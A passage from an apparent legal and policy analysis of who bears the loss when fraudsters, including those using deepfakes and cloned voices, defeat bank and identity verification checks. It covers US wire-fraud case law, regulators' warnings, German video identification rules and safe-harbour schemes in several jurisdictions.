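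Under the official commentary, a procedure need not be the best available, only reasonable for the particular customer and bank. That resembles Hand's approach, except that the judge must consider general use among other factors. A customer can still argue that the whole industry had fallen behind, but this requirement makes the argument harder than it was for the barge owners.

#### Patco

The First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012) concerned a small building company in Maine. Its bank, Ocean Bank, used a vendor's premium security package, which asked for passwords, recognised the customer's usual computers, and gave each payment a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Customers had to answer security questions if a payment scored above 750. In June 2008 the bank changed a setting so that the questions appeared for every payment over $1. This made the scores nearly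 useless, since a suspicious payment now led to the same questions as an ordinary one. It also gave any spyware on a customer's computer many more chances to record the answers.

In May 2009 criminals who had an employee's password and answers to security questions made six withdrawals from Patco's account in a week, totalling $588,851. Patco's payments had received risk scores between 10 and 214. The first fraudulent one scored 790, and the software flagged the device as very high-risk. Nobody at the bank was reading the scores. Patco found out when a notice about a failed transfer arrived by post. The bank blocked or recovered some of the money, leaving a loss of $345,444.

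The trial court ruled for the bank, but the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, reversed and held that the procedure wasn't commercially reasonable. The judges emphasised that no single failure decided the case. The bank had increased the risk with its $1 setting and had already suffered two similar frauds. It received warnings that fraud was likely, but didn't review the payments or tell the customer, though it could have done both. The judges left open whether Patco had responsibilities of its own.

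According to Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012), the technology itself met federal guidance on online banking. The bank lost because of how it used the product. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same package added manual reviews or a similar safeguard. Hand's formula also supports requiring review, since the software was already producing the warnings and someone only had to read the few that mattered. A bank has a similar problem if its selfie tool flags doubtful applications but its app approves them anyway.

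#### Choice Escrow

In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit ruled against the customer. Choice, a Missouri company that held money for people buying property, used passwords and software that recognised its employees' computers. The bank had also offered "dual control", which requires a second employee to approve each payment, but Choice declined it and signed a waiver. In November 2009 Choice forwarded the bank a warning about a new kind of fraud and asked whether the bank could limit foreign payments. The bank replied that it could not block only foreign payments, and recommended dual control again. Choice declined again, explaining that one person was often alone in the office.

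In March 2010 an attacker infected an employee's computer at Choice with a virus, copied the password, imitated the computer, and sent $440,000 to Cyprus. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Choice, not its bank, had to bear the loss. Unusually for a case about a security tool that an attacker had defeated, the judges considered how attacks had changed. Federal guidance from 2005 recommended combining two kinds of evidence of identity, such as a password and a recognised device. The judges accepted that this guidance might become obsolete, and that two kinds of evidence alone may have been inadequate by 2010. But the bank had responded to the new threat by offering dual control, which would have required the attacker to deceive two employees.

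Choice also argued that a person should have reviewed every payment. The judges accepted that this was impracticable for a bank with about 400,000 checking account customers and tens of thousands of wire transfers. Their decision is consistent with the Patco ruling, because Ocean Bank only had to review payments that its software had already marked as suspicious, which was a small burden by comparison.

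#### Experi-Metal

The Eastern District of Michigan's *Experi-Metal Inc v. Comerica Bank* (2011) shows that a bank can have a reasonable procedure and still lose in court. Comerica had recently given its business customers secure tokens, devices that help prove who is logging in. On 22 January 2009, an employee of Experi-Metal, a maker of metal car parts, followed a link in a phishing email and entered his details, including those from his token, on a criminal's website. Over the next six and a half hours, the criminal ordered more than 90 payments worth $1.9 million, most of them to places known for online crime, such as Russia and Estonia. To fund them, the criminal created a $5 million overdraft in an account that usually held nothing.

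J.P. Morgan Chase warned Comerica at about 11:30 a.m. Comerica checked with its customer and blocked outgoing payments within an hour, but didn't disconnect the criminal until 2:05 p.m. It recovered all but $561,399.

The judge had already ruled that the tokens were a commercially reasonable procedure, so the trial was mainly about good faith, which includes observing "reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Experi-Metal's expert testified that most banks had software to detect unusual payments. He named only a few and couldn't say when they had adopted it, so the judge refused to find that a bank of Comerica's size needed such software in January 2009. This sensibly guarded against hindsight, because what banks commonly did by the trial in 2011 proved little about what they did two years earlier.

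Comerica lost anyway because it had the burden of proof and offered no adequate evidence of how a fair bank would have responded to such an attack. Its expert lacked experience with online fraud. The judge added that he was inclined to think a bank dealing fairly with its customer would have stopped the payments sooner. Experi-Metal recovered its money even though its employee had given away his token details, because the court decided the case on the bank's conduct after the criminal got past the check.

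Between January 2009 and March 2010, the attackers in these three cases got past tokens, security questions and device recognition. A recent case shows that attackers can also get past dual control, the precaution that protected BancorpSouth from liability.

### Impostors and cloned voices

In May 2025 an impostor posing as a fraud prevention officer at Fifth Third Bank obtained login details from the bank's customer Hegira Health. Somebody then changed Hegira's account settings so that payments needed one person's approval instead of two. Fifth Third processed 14 transfers totalling about $2.09 million to recipients who shared a Miami address. Hegira sued, arguing that the bank's fraud-scoring software should have caught the transfers. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Eastern District of Michigan dismisses $2 million wire fraud suit* (2026), the judge dismissed the claim in July 2026.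 Under Article 4A, a security procedure counts only if the bank and customer agreed to use it, and Hegira hadn't alleged any such agreement on the fraud scoring.

This makes it harder for a company to rely on Patco, where the court treated risk scoring as part of the security procedure. It also lets a bank run a better detection system in the background without risking a claim whenever the system misses something. But a customer may get no remedy when the bank ignores warnings from a system it never promised to use.

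The report of the Hegira case doesn't mention generative AI, but a cloned voice is central to a lawsuit brought by Gary Cunningham, a 76-year-old in Texas. He says criminals got into his email, copied his voice, and persuaded his accountant to redirect a regular $20,000 transfer to an account at Pathward, a bank he had never heard of. FOX 26 Houston's *Houston senior citizen takes on bank after AI voice-clone con* reports that he is representing himself in federal court. *US Banks Sued After Artificial Intelligence Sparks $20,000 Fraudulent Transfer* (Emem, 2025) quotes him calling the banks "grossly negligent". The court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

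Cunningham's difficulty is that the voice deceived his accountant, not a bank's security tool. If she had authority to order transfers from his account, his bank can argue that it received a genuine instruction from an authorized person. A federal court in New York took a similar view of a man who ordered payments himself while a fraudster was deceiving him. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, which is written by lawyers and agrees with the ruling, says that neither a customer's age nor a scam changes the rules for wire transfers.

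A stronger test would come if a bank's own software accepted a cloned voice. Telephone calls remain an important way for customers to reach their banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *The voice fraud threat to banking* (2026). Baird Holm's *Bank Frauds and Fallout* notes that the 2005 federal guidance that helped decide Choice Escrow listed a "voice pattern" among the physical characteristics that could identify a customer. A bank that still relied on a voice match alone could point to that guidance, but the Eighth Circuit has said guidance can go out of date. The bank would do better to show that it had added a check a cloned voice can't defeat, such as calling the customer back on a known number.

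Where no security procedure is involved, courts may look for the party that was better placed to notice the deception. *California Court Holds Defendants Liable for Fraudulent Wire Transfer*, from the law firm Proskauer, describes a lawsuit settled for $475,000, in which the defendants followed an impostor's false instructions and paid him instead. The court held that they still owed the money because their lawyer had missed warning signs, including a conflict between the new instructions and the written settlement. Proskauer mentions cloned voices as a reason for companies to take more care, though even a perfect imitation wouldn't have removed that conflict.

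Individuals may get more protection than companies. Under the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank must generally refund most of an unauthorised electronic payment from a consumer's account, however good its security was. Banks have long understood that Article 4A governs wire transfers instead. New York's attorney general sued Citibank over wire transfers that thieves made from customers' accounts, and in January 2025 a federal judge refused to rule that the Act can never apply to consumers' wires. Mayer Brown (2025) reported in December that the judge had allowed Citibank to appeal. If the ruling survives, banks will face something close to a duty of result for some of these losses, even when a cloned voice defeated their security.

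### From customers' losses to regulators' duties

The payment cases apply best to rules with similar wording. The American identity rule requires a reasonable belief and procedures that are "reasonable and practicable", so an examiner could ask, as the judges did in Patco and Choice Escrow, whether the bank used the warnings it already had, whether it responded as attacks changed, and what similar banks were doing at the time. The cases carry less weight under Ofcom's "highly effective" standard, and under American sanctions law similar facts could affect only the penalty.

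Even within private law, Hand's formula doesn't apply when a statute sets its own standard. The First Circuit dismissed Patco's separate negligence claim because Article 4A specified the care that each side owed. Likewise, where the European guidelines call for liveness detection, a bank can't justify skipping it to a regulator by showing that its calculation came out at 70 fraudulent accounts instead of 83. The calculation helps where the rule leaves a choice, such as between a basic and an expensive version of the same control.

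A regulator can also act without a victim, as the Starling fine showed, whereas Patco had to lose money before it could sue. And a regulator can consider safeguards that the customer never agreed to. Fifth Third's fraud scoring was irrelevant to Hegira's claim, but a supervisor could examine how the bank set it up and what its staff did with the alerts.

The law on losses to outsiders is less settled. An Illinois appeals court has held that Fifth Third owed a duty of care to someone who wasn't its customer, and ABA Banking Journal reports that the American Bankers Association has asked the state's supreme court to reverse the decision. If the ruling stands and other states follow it, people whose money passes through a fraudulently opened account would find it easier to sue the bank that opened it. Private law would then move closer to Hand's formula, which already counts their losses.

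At trial, the judge wanted to know what a fair bank would have done on a particular day in January 2009, and Comerica couldn't tell him. This matters to any regulated firm, because regulators increasingly expect firms to be able to justify their methods. A firm defending its 2026 selfie check in 2029 will need to know what similar firms were using at the time, which upgrades it considered, and what it thought they would prevent. This will be much easier to record now than to reconstruct after a fraud.

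The defence that succeeded in Choice Escrow applies least well here. BancorpSouth escaped liability largely because the customer who lost the money had chosen the weaker procedure. A tenant whose passport an impostor uses to open a bank account has made no such choice. If a bank lets applicants choose between a signed digital credential and a quick selfie, the person who picks the selfie may be the impostor, and the bank can't treat that choice as the victim's consent.

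## When a known weakness ends reasonable reliance

Under the cost-benefit test, reasonable care depends on how much fraud a firm has reason to expect, so the care required can change on the day the firm learns of a new attack. Lawyers say a firm has notice once it knows, or the law treats it as knowing, that attackers can defeat its tool. A firm can often defend its reliance on a tool before notice, even if the tool failed, but it has to explain why it kept relying on the tool afterwards.

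### Four states of knowledge

An attack may be previously unknown, demonstrated by researchers, the subject of a regulator's warning, or already successful against the same firm.

If nobody knew of the attack, the firm could not have prepared for it, and the failure alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The firm still needs defences that don't depend on recognising the attack, such as payment monitoring. It also needs records it can review later, including copies of customers' account-opening documents. FinCEN (2024) reports that institutions often find generated identity documents by reviewing those documents a second time.

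Firms will probably use novelty as an excuse more often than they should, because any attack is new if described in enough detail. A face generator released last week is new, but using a generated face to defeat an identity check is not. It helps to ask whether the firm's tests covered that kind of attack. If a new generator defeats a tool that had passed a serious injection test, the firm can fairly call it a surprise, but if nobody had tested the tool against injection attacks, the generator's age hardly matters.

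Once researchers have demonstrated an attack, a careful firm checks whether it would work on the firm's own tool. Often it won't work. For example, the self-teaching attack on card-fraud detectors would probably learn slowly against money-laundering monitoring. A firm that replaced its software after every paper would waste a lot of money, but asking the vendor about the attack costs almost nothing. The firm should move faster if the researchers beat commercial products, worked remotely and spent little. A large bank with a fraud team can hardly claim to have missed a widely reported demonstration. A small dating site has a better excuse, especially if its contract requires the vendor to warn it about such attacks.

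Once a regulator has warned of a threat, the firms it supervises can't claim they didn't know about it. They should work out how the warning applies to their own checks, and record what they changed and why they left the rest alone.

Once an attack has defeated a firm's tool, the firm knows that the attack works against that tool at the settings it uses. It has to limit the damage, look for earlier impostors and tell its vendor. In the Patco case, two earlier frauds of a similar kind counted against the bank. The firm needn't have a perfect replacement ready, but it can't just wait for one. Suppose a new method gets 200 impostors a year past a bank's check, and a better tool will take six months to install. If the bank does nothing in the meantime, it opens another 100 false accounts. If it starts sending doubtful applications after two weeks to reviewers who catch 60% of these impostors,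 it opens about 45.

A firm may also not realise that an attack has beaten its checks, for instance because staff closed a false account as ordinary fraud without asking how the impostor got in. The law can deal with this by asking what the firm should have known. The case is harder when an attack beats one bank and the vendor learns of it but doesn't tell its other clients. Under the outsourcing rules, the vendor's carelessness counts as the client bank's own. It is less clear whether the vendor's knowledge does too, but a vendor that keeps returning pass results it has reason to doubt is probably being careless, which would put the client bank in breach as well.

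### Official warnings since 2024

Financial regulators began to warn specifically about deepfakes and identity checks in late 2024. New York's financial regulator wrote to the firms it supervises in October, and FinCEN issued its alert on 13 November. Arnold & Porter's *FinCEN Issues Alert on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes* (2024) treats both as part of a growing official concern. Phelps Dunbar's *FinCEN, FINRA Offer Steps to Manage AML and Fraud Risks* (2025) combines advice from FinCEN and FINRA, the brokers' regulator. FATF followed in December 2025 with "Horizon Scan", a report on future AI-related threats and, according to Patomak's *Combatting AI-Enabled Fraud*, ways to reduce them.

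| Date | Authority | What firms should do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New York State Department of Financial Services | Include AI in risk assessments; consider avoiding text messages, voice and video as ways to authenticate people; prefer methods a deepfake can't imitate, such as physical security keys |
| November 2024 | FinCEN | Look for inconsistencies between a customer's photo, documents and profile; use multifactor authentication and live audio or video checks; report suspected deepfakes |
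| January 2025 | FINRA | Look for phone numbers and email addresses shared between applications; limit automated approval of several accounts for one customer |
| September 2025 | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Prepare for deepfakes that defeat biometric checks or impersonate staff and customers |
| September 2025 | eSafety, Australia | Try to stop children using deepfakes or AI tools to look older |
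| December 2025 | FATF | Among other measures, confirm a customer's identity with information from independent sources |

American advice isn't entirely consistent. New York told firms to consider avoiding video for authentication, and a month later FinCEN listed live video checks among its best practices. New York was mainly concerned with people logging in to a firm's systems and FinCEN with people proving who they are, but a convincing live deepfake threatens both. FinCEN acknowledges that criminals may be able to answer live prompts with generated video, though it says their answers may contain inconsistencies. It adds that criminals may try to avoid a live check by claiming technical problems or asking to switch to another channel. Some tools can also flag signs that a video isn't coming directly from a camera.

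These documents give a firm little it could turn into a specification. FinCEN's alert has no error rates and no list of failing products. New York's regulator stated that its letter added no requirements to its existing rules, and FATF's reports do not bind banks directly. A firm would not be in breach merely by ignoring one of these warnings, but the warnings are evidence of what a careful firm had reason to know on a given date.

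### Is a general warning enough?

No court appears to have decided whether a general warning about deepfakes gives a bank notice that its own selfie tool is weak. A bank can argue that it doesn't, because FinCEN sent its 2024 warning to every financial institution in the United States, including some whose tools were probably sound. If that warning put all of them on notice, then being on notice would not distinguish careful firms from careless ones. The bank might add that it adopted the live check FinCEN recommended.

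A general warning gives a firm a reason to investigate. Under what American lawyers call inquiry notice, someone who has good reason to investigate and doesn't may be treated as knowing what an investigation would have revealed.

Suppose two banks read the alert in November 2024, and impostors with generated faces get past both banks' checks in March 2025. The first bank had asked its vendor about injection attacks, seen a recent test result, and added a second check for doubtful applications. It has a good defence, even though its tool failed. The second bank had filed the alert away and done nothing. If its vendor would have admitted, when asked, that nobody had tested the tool against injection attacks, it is fair to treat the bank as if it had known.

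If the second bank's vendor would have produced an equally good test result, asking would not have exposed a weakness, so the bank could argue in a private lawsuit that its failure to ask caused no loss. A regulator could still object to the bank's procedures, as the FCA did to Starling's.

This approach requires little of firms that take warnings seriously. In Choice Escrow, the bank won even though its only response to a customer's warning was to recommend dual control again. But inquiry notice isn't enough where the law requires actual knowledge, as in the Fourth Circuit's credit union case.

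A warning issued to banks in one country can also be used as evidence against a bank in another. FinCEN did not address its alert to ABN AMRO, but the bank's fraud staff could have read it online by 2025. A large bank would struggle to argue that it was unaware of a threat that a foreign financial authority had publicly described. FATF's report came out in December 2025, probably too late to affect the Amsterdam case, but it makes the same argument harder for banks in other countries from 2026.

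### Video identification in Germany

The German authorities had a much more specific warning in 2022, about one method of checking identity, and they disagreed about what to do.

In video identification, a customer shows their face and an identity document over a live video link. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, accepted the method in 2014 and set the current conditions in *Circular 3/2017 (GW)* (2017). The finance ministry reasoned that the customer and the bank's employee could see and speak to each other, so the law could treat the customer as present. That reasoning depends on the video being genuine.

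Under the circular's conditions, a trained employee must examine at least three randomly selected security features of the document, vary the questions, and ask the customer to make movements that would expose a manipulated image. If the picture is poor or anything seems uncertain, the employee must stop. The bank must record the whole session and keep the recording for five years.

BaFin's circular also required an evaluation of the method whenever there was a reason for one, such as a security incident, and in any case within three years of the circular taking effect on 15 June 2017. The evaluation had to consider whether the conditions were still adequate given advances in technology.

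#### The 2022 demonstration

erdgeist (2022), in *Chaos Computer Club hacks Video-Ident*, announced on 10 August that Martin Tschirsich, a researcher with the German hackers' association, had defeated six video identification products. He used manipulated video, free software and cheap materials, and fooled both human operators and automated checks. With the consent of a test subject, he then got into that person's electronic health record and could see prescriptions and diagnoses. In principle he could have done the same to any of 73 million people with public health insurance.

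Kastl and Tschirsich (2024) later estimated the effort at about a week and wrote that the weakness had been publicly known since 2017, the year of BaFin's circular. The club pointed out that the attack didn't need the latest deepfakes. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and its data protection authorities had already warned about the method, and in 2020 the federal data protection commissioner had declared it inadmissible for health data that needed a very high level of protection. The government had replied that it knew of no concrete security incident.

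That reply shows why it matters what a firm or an authority knows. Before August 2022, the authorities had expert warnings but no public proof. The demonstration provided that proof, although it didn't show that criminals had used the method against a bank.

#### What the authorities did

gematik, the agency responsible for Germany's digital health network, banned video identification there within days of learning about the attack. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected to a blanket ban, arguing that patients needed easy access to their records and that health insurers should immediately readmit vendors without security gaps. It had a point, since six defeated products don't prove that a seventh is weak. But in August 2022, nobody outside the vendors could easily tell which products were safe, and for medical records a mistake can't be undone.

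The ban didn't last for everyone. Nect (2022), a vendor in Hamburg, announced on 1 December that insurers could again use its method, which relies on biometric software, to register people for their online services, less than four months after it was banned.

BaFin left its circular in force and does not appear to have published any reassessment after the attack. It may have had reasons to act differently from gematik. A bank can monitor an account after opening it and stop a suspicious payment, whereas an intruder who has read a diagnosis has already done the harm. Banning the method would also have removed a remote option that many honest customers used. But BaFin had not published this reasoning, and its circular called for an evaluation after a security incident.

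A German bank could therefore keep using the method after August 2022 with official support, but it still had to use its own judgment. The circular requires banks to train staff at least once a year, and again when they become aware of new potential for fraud. A careful bank would have retrained its staff and asked its provider whether the product was one of the six. Tschirsich also asked what to do about identity checks already completed. German banks were well placed to answer that question because they had up to five years of recordings to re-examine.

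#### The law now

In April 2024, the finance ministry proposed a firmer legal basis for video identification. According to PayTechLaw's *Video identification*, the draft ordinance described the method as a "bridging technology" until more automated methods became widespread. Any firm offering it would also have to offer a check using the electronic identity card, and supervisors could exclude the method for the firms they oversee. The draft also allowed banks to test fully automated checks, but not on high-risk customers, and only after the BSI had confirmed that comparable security was possible.

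Industry groups pushed back on the draft. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf der GwVideoIdentV* (2024), from the main association of German banks, welcomed the draft's aim but called the 2017 conditions mature and largely in line with current technical security. The vendor IDnow objected that the draft would exclude many European identity documents, according to *Verordnung zur geldwäscherechtlichen Identifizierung durch Videoidentifizierung (GwVideoIdentV)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister). In a June 2026 entry in the same register, another industry body warned that tighter conditions could make the method practically unusable. The register still listed the ordinance as a draft in July 2026, more than two years after the ministry published it.

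In the meantime, the answer depends on who supervises the firm. The Bavarian interior ministry's *Auslegungs- und Anwendungshinweise zum Geldwäschegesetz (GwG) Anlage 1* (2025) does not permit video identification under BaFin's conditions until further notice. According to the guidance, the finance ministry can approve such methods by ordinance, so the ban seems to rest more on the missing ordinance than on the 2022 attack. A bank in Munich can therefore identify a customer by video, but an estate agent there can't.

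European law will replace this arrangement on 10 July 2027, when the EU regulation takes over from the German money-laundering act, according to Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt (2026), a regional authority in Hesse. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) will set the detailed rules for identity checks. AMLA sent the draft to the European Commission for adoption on 30 September. Based on the earlier European draft, Wirtz and Raab, in *Germany*, expected that from 2027 banks could use video identification only in justified exceptional cases and under stricter conditions. Liang (2026) reports in *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* that the final draft still covers alternative digital methods alongside documents and electronic credentials.

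Vendors and banks disagree about that alternative route. IDnow's *AMLA rewrites AML rules* argues that the fallback in the consultation draft, a remote scan of a document, is less secure and would leave a gap for criminals to exploit. IDnow would probably gain from stricter rules on its cheaper competitors, but the Chaos Computer Club's result supports its concern. The European Banking Federation's *EBF feedback on AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on Customer Due Diligence* (2026) asks for existing remote checks to continue until the EU's digital identity tools are in use. The dates support the banks' request, since IT Finanzmagazin's *Sproof erklärt Video-Ident für erledigt und öffnet eine EUDI-Sandbox* (2026) reports that banks do not have to accept the EU's digital identity wallet until the end of 2027, about five months after the regulation starts to apply. It also cites an estimate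 by the consultancy PwC that medium-sized firms can hardly manage the connection alone.

### Five ways to move the standard

The German authorities tried or proposed several ways to keep a standard up to date. Regulators elsewhere have the same options.

| Mechanism | Main cost | Time a firm needs | Risk of shutting out genuine users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review of the rules | Officials' time | Weeks or months after the rules change | Low |
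| Expiry dates for approvals | Repeated laboratory tests | Little, if it knows the date in advance | Low, unless a renewal is late |
| Retesting after a new attack | Urgent tests at unpredictable times | Weeks to test, months to replace a tool | Moderate, if firms tighten settings while they wait |
| Duty to report defeats | Staff time, and the fear of admitting fault | Days | None directly |
| Withdrawing a method | Lost customers and a rushed replacement | Often none | High |

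Periodic review is inexpensive but slow. If a new attack is equally likely to appear at any point in a three-year cycle, the next review will be 18 months away on average. BaFin's experience suggests that missed reviews are a worse problem. Its review deadline passed in June 2020, and the 2017 text was still in use when the finance ministry drafted its ordinance in 2024. A regulator that misses its own review date faces no obvious penalty, and the old rule continues.

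An expiry date reverses that default, because the approval ends unless someone shows that the tool still works. This fits the Chaos Computer Club's demand that providers prove their security through regular independent tests under realistic attack, instead of leaving outsiders to prove a weakness. Legislators can put a similar update clause into a safe harbour. Vendors with few clients would bear a higher expense per client, though. If an annual test costs £50,000, a vendor with 100 clients needs £500 from each, but one with five clients needs £10,000. A laboratory backlog can also force a sound tool out of use when its approval expires, so a short extension for vendors that applied on time would be sensible.

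Retesting after a new attack focuses effort where the danger has changed. Somebody has to decide which attacks require a retest, and the vendor is a poor choice because it pays for the test and may lose the approval. BaFin's circular required an evaluation after an incident, but the published text made nobody responsible for starting one and set no deadline. A rule would work better if a public body such as the BSI could order a test of specific products within, say, 30 days. Researchers could then send it their findings, and vendors that passed could show their clients the result.

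That kind of trigger needs information about defeats. FinCEN asks institutions to put a standard key term in their reports of suspected deepfake fraud so that it can find them. Such reports had started to increase in 2023, so FinCEN's 2024 alert reached other banks roughly one to two years after the first signs. Banks can't count on hearing sooner from each other, because suspicious activity reports are confidential. A separate duty to report a defeated tool to the vendor and the regulator within a few days would be faster. Firms may resist it, because reporting a defeat also proves they had notice. Regulators could reduce that resistance by giving credit for prompt reports, as OFAC does for sanctions violations, but firms could still report only the impostors they had found.

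Withdrawing a method protects people fastest but does the most harm to honest users. In the earlier example of a bank with 99,000 genuine applicants and 210 successful attackers a year, suppose four in ten genuine applicants could use no other remote method. Withdrawing the selfie check for a month would keep out about 17 impostors and turn away about 3,300 genuine applicants, or nearly 190 for each impostor. Many of them could wait or visit a branch, but some need an account to receive their wages. The case for withdrawal is stronger where the harm is irreversible or a good alternative is available. Germany's electronic identity card was an alternative, but erdgeist complained that hardly anyone used its online function even after ten years.

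Regulators can reduce the harm by withdrawing a method only partly. They could suspend only the products that failed, as Bitkom wanted, or allow the method only for accounts with low payment limits. They can also require firms to offer a stronger method alongside the weaker one, as the German draft proposed. This takes longer to prepare but gives customers an alternative if regulators have to withdraw the weaker method.

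The time firms get to comply has varied widely. gematik gave them almost none. BaFin issued stricter conditions in June 2016 and then suspended them until the end of the year, and PayTechLaw's *BaFin pulls back on plans to modify administrative practices on video identification* predicted that even this delay would be too short. When BaFin tried again in 2017, it gave firms about nine weeks. The 2024 draft ordinance would have applied new conditions from the start of the quarter after publication, at most about three months later, and an association of foreign banks asked for longer. The EU allowed three years for its new regulation.

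Three years is reasonable for rebuilding a bank's whole sign-up process, but an attacker can do a lot of damage in that time. A regulator can give firms a few weeks to adopt temporary measures, such as payment limits or human review, and longer to replace the tool. A firm that met the first deadline could defend using the weakened tool while it installed a better one.

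## Safe harbours for firms whose checks were fooled

A firm that replaced a weakened tool in good time may still have to persuade a regulator or judge, years later, that its response was reasonable. A safe harbour spares it most of that argument by setting out in advance the steps it must take. The American clause that lets a bank rely on a brokerage's identity check works this way, but it doesn't cover software vendors. Ofcom offers British websites no such protection, and treats a certified age check only as evidence in a site's favour. Legislators have written broader protections for employers, app developers and companies that lose personal data, and some of these could serve as models for protecting a bank whose selfie check lets in an impostor.

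### The British employer's excuse

British employers have to check that the people they hire are allowed to work in the country. The Home Office, the interior ministry, can fine an employer that hires someone who isn't. Its *Code of practice on preventing illegal working* (2024) sets the maximum at £45,000 a worker for a first breach and £60,000 for repeat breaches. An employer can be fined even if it didn't know the worker was ineligible, but it has a "statutory excuse" if it ran the prescribed check before the person started work. An employer that hired three impostors could owe £135,000 for a first breach unless it had checked them properly.

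The ministry's *Employer's guide to right to work checks* (2025) describes three kinds of check. In a manual check, the employer obtains an original document of a type on an official list, checks that it is genuine and belongs to the applicant, and keeps a dated copy. The employer must physically hold the document, but the applicant may appear by live video. For most people with a digital immigration status, the employer enters a code on a government website and compares the photograph there with the applicant. For people with British or Irish passports, the employer can instead pay a digital verification service to check the passport remotely.

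An employer loses the excuse if it knew the document was false or that the person had no right to do the work. It also loses the excuse if the deception was "reasonably apparent", which the guide defines as something an untrained person could be expected to notice by looking carefully without technological aids.

This definition has barely changed since the scheme began. The Border and Immigration Agency's *Prevention of Illegal Working* (2008) described the same untrained person, who had to look "carefully, but briefly". The word "briefly" has since been dropped and the maximum penalty has risen from £10,000 to £60,000, but employers still don't need a scanner. That was sensible when the typical fraud was a badly printed residence permit, because the law could not reasonably expect a café owner to have a forensic examiner's skills.

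Generative AI makes the definition much more generous, because an employer that meets applicants by video is protected against any false face good enough to fool an ordinary viewer. Buying software that detects such faces adds no protection and might even reduce it, because a warning from the software could help the Home Office to show that the employer knew. *The Immigration (Restrictions on Employment) Order 2007* (2007) originally required "all reasonable steps" to check a document's validity, which could one day include a cheap scan, but the guide's definition suggests that no scan is needed.

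The rules for digital verification services change. An employer that uses one has the excuse only if it reasonably believes the service followed the official guidance, and it must still compare the photograph with the person who turns up. The service's own duties come from a separate rulebook, the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes' *Supplementary code for digital right to work checks (1.0) pre-release* (2026), which requires at least a medium level of confidence in the person's identity, measured by a government standard. The code ties each certificate to a version of the rules, and certificates under the old version lapse. The service must also give the employer a record of the versions it was certified against on the day of the check.

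This is a good division of labour. The vendor has to keep up with new attacks, because it understands them, and the employer has to confirm that the certificate was current and that the right person came to work, which a café owner can do. However, the protection depends on the quality of the rules, and a service can meet them and still miss an attack that nobody had thought of when officials wrote them.

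Until recently, an employer could use an uncertified service for digital checks. From 1 October 2026, organisations that choose digital checks must use a provider on the government's register, according to EIN (2026), an immigration law information service. The law now also covers some working arrangements beyond ordinary employment. Morgan Lewis' *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 2* (2026) explains that the draft code offers a separate excuse to businesses whose workers come through contractors, agencies or platforms.

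The same law firm's *Expansion of UK Right to Work Rules, Part 3* (2026) describes further changes in the draft code. An employer that uses software to compare faces must get it from a registered provider, keep the comparison, and give people whom the software can't match another way to prove who they are. An employer that is the victim of deliberate fraud despite running the check and keeping suitable controls can ask the Home Office to take this into account. These controls might include keeping a photograph and checking identity again on the first day. The draft adds some discretion to a scheme that had mostly worked by fixed steps.

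### Age signals in California, Texas and Utah

California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, protects companies that pass on information about a user's age. According to CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025), the company behind a phone's or computer's operating system asks for the user's age or birth date during setup, then sends apps a signal that puts the user in one of four groups (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult). App developers must ask for the signal and treat it as the main indicator of age unless they have clear evidence that it is wrong.

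A company that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for an erroneous signal or for what a developer does with it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the test takes account of "available technology" and reasonable technical limitations. If a company doesn't meet that test, the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, according to an April 2026 analysis by the California State Assembly. If an app negligently gave 10,000 children the wrong treatment, the maximum would be $25 million.

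Developers get less protection. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, they aren't liable when someone other than the registered user picks up the device, such as a child who borrows a parent's phone. But a developer may not wilfully disregard clear and convincing evidence it holds, such as a profile in which a supposed adult names her primary school. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that the signal gives a developer "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, so a developer told that a user is 14 can't later plead ignorance under a children's privacy law.

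A child can defeat this system without generative AI, because the Act relies on the age that someone enters during set-up. The check is weak but fairly honest, since the signal only passes on what the account holder entered and nobody has to pretend that it proves anything. The term "available technology" could eventually require more of operating systems, but courts would have to decide when. Other child-protection laws still apply, so a website that must verify ages under another statute can't assume that the signal is enough.

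The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor approved amendments to all five of its main sections on 10 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's legislative tracking page *AB 1856* (2026). KQED's *AI Toy Ban, Age Gates* (2026) reports that the industry may also challenge California's new child-safety rules before they take effect.

In 2025, Texas and Utah passed laws requiring app stores to verify ages and obtain a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. Both states protect a developer that relied in good faith on the store's information. Utah protects the developer only against claims under its Act, and only if the developer met its own duties under that Act. If a teenager fools the store's check with an AI-generated passport, these laws protect the developer that received the "adult" label unless it had reason to distrust the label.

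Neither Texas nor Utah sets a schedule for stores to update their checks. Texas requires a "commercially reasonable" method and Utah requires one reasonably designed to be accurate, so a store may have to improve its method as better ones appear. The developer's protection doesn't depend on whether the store does this, so a developer has little reason to ask how the store checked.

Court rulings may determine how useful these protections are. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom* (2025) gave the planned start dates as 1 January 2026 for the Texas law and 6 May 2026 for the Utah law. On 23 December 2025 a federal judge in Austin temporarily blocked the Texas law on free speech grounds, comparing it to making every bookshop check the age of every customer at the door. Texas appealed. The judge objected to the duty to check ages, not to the protection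 for developers, but developers would no longer need the protection if the duty were struck down.

### Ohio's framework that moves

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, covers stolen data rather than false customers, but it has the clearest rule for keeping a safe harbour up to date. When criminals steal personal information from a business and the victims sue, the business has a defence if it had a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, the ISO/IEC 27000 standards or one of several federal security rules. The program must also suit the firm's size, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of available tools.

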